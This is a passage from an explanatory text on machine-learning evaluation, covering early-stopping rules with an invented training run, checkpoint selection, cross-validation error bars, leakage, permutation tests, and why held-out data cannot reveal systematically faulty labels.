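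These formulas assume that cases are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated the standard error on one such test, DROP, as 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for shared passages. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated health studies with many recordings per person and no real effect. A statistical test that treated every recording as independent still found an effect in 70% to 80% of the studies.

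Choosing the peak of a curve can also make overfitting appear where there is none. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and any two of them differ in correctness on 25 of the 500 cases. The best score would average about 1.3 points above the mean of all 20, so the curve would seem to decline from its peak even though the checkpoints had not become worse. Scoring the peak checkpoint and a later one on fresh cases removes this bias.

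Averaging can reveal small differences between training runs. Wang describes two runs scored on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, their scores differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints removed much of the prediction noise, which raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Adding questions doesn't always help as much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a school science benchmark, were more reliable for choosing between models than the far larger MMLU benchmark.

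### Early stopping on an invented run

Early stopping uses the validation curve to determine when training ends. With a patience of $T$, training ends when the validation measure has not improved for $T$ checks in a row, and the engineer keeps the best checkpoint.

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, defined three other kinds of rule. They divide training into strips of five epochs and check validation loss at the end of each strip. Let $V(t)$ be the validation loss at epoch $t$ and $V_{\min}(t)$ the lowest so far. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current loss exceeds that minimum:

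$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{V(t)}{V_{\min}(t)} - 1\right).$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ stops training when validation loss exceeds its lowest value so far by more than $\alpha$ percent. The rule $UP_s$ stops training when validation loss has risen in $s$ successive strips (fixed-length runs of epochs), however small the rises.

The rule $PQ_\alpha$ allows for how fast training loss is still changing, because rapid progress may yet undo a rise in validation loss. It measures progress within a strip as

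$$P(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\text{average training loss in the strip}}{\text{lowest training loss in the strip}} - 1\right),$$

and stops when $GL(t)/P(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$. The table shows an invented run.

| Epoch | Validation loss | $GL$ | $P$ | $GL/P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 40 | 0.04 |
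| 30 | 0.57 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.55 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 15 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 0.58 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 7.3 | 8 | 0.91 |
| 55 | 0.63 | 14.5 | 6 | 2.42 |

$GL_2$ and $UP_1$ stop training at epoch 20, and a patience of two checks stops it at epoch 25. All three keep the checkpoint from epoch 15, with a loss of 0.60, because a small, brief rise in the loss triggers them. $GL_5$, $UP_2$ and $PQ_{0.5}$ stop training at epoch 45, and a patience of three checks stops it at epoch 50. These four keep the checkpoint from epoch 35, with a loss of 0.55.

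None of the rules accounts for the size of the validation set. A rise from 0.60 to 0.62 might be clear evidence of overfitting with 50,000 cases and noise with 500, but $GL_2$ stops training either way.

Real validation error curves can be much more jagged. One of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205, but its error was only 1.1% below that of a minimum at epoch 45. Across 1,296 runs of small networks on 12 problems, the slowest stopping rules took about four times as long as the fastest and gave about 4% lower test error. In about 60% of runs, the fastest rules found the best validation result that any rule reached, compared with about 80% for the slowest. Prechelt therefore recommends fast rules unless a small improvement is worth a lot of extra training.

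Every rule in the example would also miss a second descent. Suppose the invented run had continued, and validation loss had climbed to 0.80 by epoch 200 before falling to 0.50 by epoch 1,000. Validation performance would have worsened after epoch 35, but stopping there would have been premature. The rules could likewise stop a grokking network before it generalised. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, expresses doubt that more elaborate stopping rules can reliably catch the lowest point of such curves. The simplest safeguard is to let at least one run continue to a fixed, generous limit and save its checkpoints, though a second descent could still begin after that limit.

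### Checkpoints chosen by loss or by accuracy

Validation loss and validation accuracy are often best at different checkpoints, because loss depends on the model's confidence and accuracy doesn't. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.8% to 73.6%.

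In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested which measure to use for choosing a checkpoint. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs and compared each selected checkpoint's test score with the best test score at any epoch. The table covers networks trained on cross-entropy and judged by macro-F1, a classification score that gives every class equal weight. Each entry is the 95th percentile of the relative shortfall from the best score.

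| Validation measure | Choosing from the full run | Stopping with a patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31% | 34% |
| Macro-F1 | 17% | 43% |

Macro-F1 worked better than the loss for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run but worse for deciding when to stop training, probably because it changes in jumps and can stay flat for 20 epochs while the loss is still improving. This reversal did not appear in image classifiers trained on cross-entropy, where choosing by accuracy gave far smaller shortfalls in accuracy than choosing by cross-entropy, with or without early stopping.

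The shortfalls are probably larger because the best test score at any epoch is partly due to chance, and because a patience of 20 is short for a run of 20,000 epochs. An engineer could use loss to decide when to stop and the target measure to choose among the saved checkpoints. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying such combinations but did not test them.

### Whether a small gap predicts a better model

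The gap between a model's test error and its training error is quick to compute and indicates how well training error can stand in for population risk. People often treat a large gap as a warning that a model is fragile. Bhattacharyya, Vaughan and Nair (2022) tested this in *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms*. They trained 1,512 random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The forest with the lowest validation error had a larger gap than another good forest, but it showed no lack of robustness when they made small changes to the inputs. They caution against judging robustness by the gap alone, but note that this result comes from one dataset.

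This agrees with the earlier regression, where adding a million weak features nearly doubled the gap while slightly lowering the error.

The gap between training and validation error is more useful for deciding what to try next. When validation error is high, more data or a stronger penalty may help if the gap is large. If the gap is small, the model may be too simple, or the labels may be too noisy for any model to do better. A contaminated test set shrinks the gap, which would lead to the wrong remedy.

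### Cross-validation

Cross-validation tests whether a learning procedure performs well on cases left out of training. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, stress that it estimates the procedure's average performance over many possible training sets. It is less informative about the one model a team plans to use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares, it estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets rather than the error of the model at hand. Cross-validation may therefore not show a team that an unlucky training sample has made its model worse than average.

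Repeating the random split reduces noise, but the scores are correlated because they reuse the same cases. If one split has variance $\sigma^2$ and holds out a fraction $t$ of the data, a standard approximation for the average of $K$ splits is

$$\sigma^2\left(t + \frac{1-t}{K}\right).$$

With 20% held out, five splits cut the variance to 36% of its original value, and no number of splits can cut it below 20%, which is the variance that five times as many test cases would give. Eve and colleagues found larger gains on real data, where 20 splits reduced the noise from finite test sets as much as a test set 11 times as large would have.

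Cross-validation produces false alarms when people trust its usual error bars. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested 2,047 tabular datasets and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time. People can therefore easily read too much into small differences between algorithms.

Roth also measured how much various mistakes inflate ROC AUC. Rescaling the data before splitting them, which textbooks forbid, changed the score by at most 0.005. Reporting the best of ten random seeds inflated it by 0.045 on average. Choosing features using the full dataset mattered mainly when there were many features relative to the number of cases, when it added 0.018.

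Random splits can also hide a change over time, because both parts contain earlier and later cases. Roth found that this inflated AUC by 0.023 on average on datasets with genuine timestamps. Splitting by date tests whether a model works on later cases, and splitting by person tests whether it works on new people.

### An untouched final test set

After a model is selected, scoring it once on cases that played no part in any decision tests whether the validation score still predicts performance. A test score somewhat below the validation score is normal.

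A model can score much lower on test data than on validation data for more than one reason. In the radio-beam study, a classifier chosen at epoch 67 scored 69.0% on validation data and 62.8% on test data. A second method, chosen at epoch 1, fell from 69.1% to 61.8%. Choosing the epoch by validation score could explain some of these drops, but the test set may also be harder. Scoring a model fixed in advance on both sets would help separate these causes, because selection cannot have inflated its validation score.

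The final test does not detect contamination, faulty labels or differences between the test population and future users. It also stops being a final test if the team makes changes and then runs it again.

### Error against the amount of data

Training the same method on increasing amounts of the data shows whether its errors come from having too little data. In the earlier regression with 10 coefficients, the expected errors on training labels and fresh labels are 0.5 and 1.5 with 20 cases, 0.9 and 1.1 with 100, and 0.99 and 1.01 with 1,000. More data should help if the two errors are still converging, but more data of the same kind won't help much if they have already met at a high value.

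This check can raise a false alarm if the team keeps hyperparameters that suit the full dataset, since smaller samples often need stronger penalties. More data can also make a model worse over some range of dataset sizes. In a smallest-norm regression with 100 inputs, the double-descent formulas given earlier imply that noise adds about ten times as much error with 90 cases as with 50. A team that tried only those two sizes would wrongly conclude that extra data always hurts.

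The curves also converge when every label is wrong in the same systematic way, so convergence doesn't show that the model has learned the right thing.

### Refitting on shuffled labels

A permutation test checks whether a classifier has found real structure by shuffling the labels, which destroys any real connection between them and the inputs. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) examines this method. The analyst shuffles the labels $B$ times, reruns the analysis each time, and counts the number $r$ of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is $(1+r)/(B+1)$.

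A label-shuffling test should be scored on held-out cases, because a flexible network can fit shuffled training labels perfectly. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who reuse published models, describes a ROC AUC near 0.5 as the expected result after shuffling and a much higher score as a possible sign of leakage or an error in the evaluation. For example, a program that selects features using the test labels will also find features that match the shuffled test labels by chance.

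The analyst has to repeat the model search in every shuffle. In simulations with no real effect and eight candidate pipelines, Alve found that shuffling only after choosing the winner gave false positives 24% of the time, compared with 4% when repeating the search in every shuffle. The shuffled AUC averaged 0.557 with the search and 0.479 without it. A shuffled score somewhat above 0.5 can therefore reflect ordinary selection bias rather than a programming error.

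Shuffling can't detect an input that reveals the answer. If a medical dataset includes a column for a drug that doctors prescribe only after a diagnosis, the model will use it and score very well. Shuffling breaks the connection between the drug and the diagnosis, so the score falls to chance and the original result looks sound. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage, therefore calls the test "diagnostic rather than dispositive".

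### Fresh and altered test cases

Researchers can check whether an old test score still reflects population risk by collecting new cases with the original procedure and scoring models on them. If scores drop, the size of the drop doesn't show its cause. Roth cites the drop on new ImageNet images as evidence that years of reusing the old test set had inflated scores, whereas Recht and colleagues, who collected the new images, attributed it mostly to the new images being harder. Comparing models that had different opportunities to adapt to the old test set helps separate the two explanations.

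Altering known cases, for example by changing the numbers in a maths problem, takes less work than collecting new ones. As with the modified coding tasks described earlier, a lower score on the altered cases may only mean that the changes made them harder.

Pairing each original with its altered version makes the estimate more precise, but mainly when the changes are mild. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for mild digital corruption of images and by less than 10% for the most extreme changes. Testing on altered cases does not reveal weaknesses that the alterations don't test. If every version of a maths problem needs the same formula, a model that has memorised the formula will pass them all.

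### A proxy against a more trusted measure

The most direct check for a misspecified proxy is to plot it during optimisation alongside a measure that people trust more. Gao and colleagues did this by scoring each policy with both the proxy and the gold reward model. In ordinary development, the trusted measure might be expert review, a medical outcome or a month of real use. If the proxy keeps improving while the trusted measure gets worse, further optimisation is probably harmful.

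Trusted measurements are often expensive, so people make few of them, and an apparent decline in the trusted measure may be noise. The proxy and the trusted measure may also differ in ways unrelated to overfitting. In the radio-beam study, *Residual-Calibrated Multimodal Spatiotemporal Learning for Future Beam Prediction*, the second method's average training reward rose from 0.56 to 0.64 over 30 epochs while its validation accuracy fell from 69.1% to 67.1%. The paper notes that overfitting could explain this, but that one run and two differently defined measures do not establish the cause.

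This check misses faults that both measures share. If the proxy and an automatic judge both favour long answers, both scores will rise as the answers get padded.

### From patterns to causes

The table lists four common patterns, with a likely cause of each and a way to test it.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Other explanations | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training improves, validation worsens | The model is fitting noise | Sampling noise, or growing overconfidence with stable accuracy | Compare checkpoints on the same fresh cases, by loss and by accuracy |
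| Validation improves, test worsens | The team has selected for luck on the validation set | A small test set, or different populations | Score the same checkpoints on new validation cases |
| Old test score holds, fresh test score falls | Adaptation to the old test, or contamination | Harder or different new cases | Compare the drop with that of models that could not have adapted |
| Every held-out proxy improves, trusted measure falls | The proxy measures the wrong thing | Noise or a fault in the trusted measure | Examine cases where the two measures disagree |

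To see the test score worsen over several rounds, a team has to score the test set several times. If the team then acts on those scores, the test set becomes a second validation set.

### Why held-out data cannot reveal a faulty measure

Holding out data prevents a model from benefiting from errors particular to its training sample, but doesn't help if the same error affects every sample. Suppose the doctors who label a set of scans always mistake one rare kind of tumour, present in 5% of scans, for harmless tissue. Model A copies the mistake and is right about everything else, while Model B is right about every scan. On held-out scans labelled by the same doctors, Model A scores 100% and Model B scores about 95%.

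A is right on 95% of scans and B on 100%, but on any scans that these doctors label, A scores 100% and B scores 95%. A validation set, cross-validation and a new set of scans would therefore all give A the higher score, and more data would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

Biopsies would reveal the fault because they don't depend on the doctors' reading of the scans. To choose between the models with few biopsies, the team could test only the scans on which A and B disagree. Twenty such biopsies would all show that B was right, whereas a random selection would need about 400 scans to include 20 disagreements. But if every model had copied the doctors' mistake, there would be no disagreements, and the team would also need biopsies for a random sample. A sample of 100 scans would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one mislabelled tumour.
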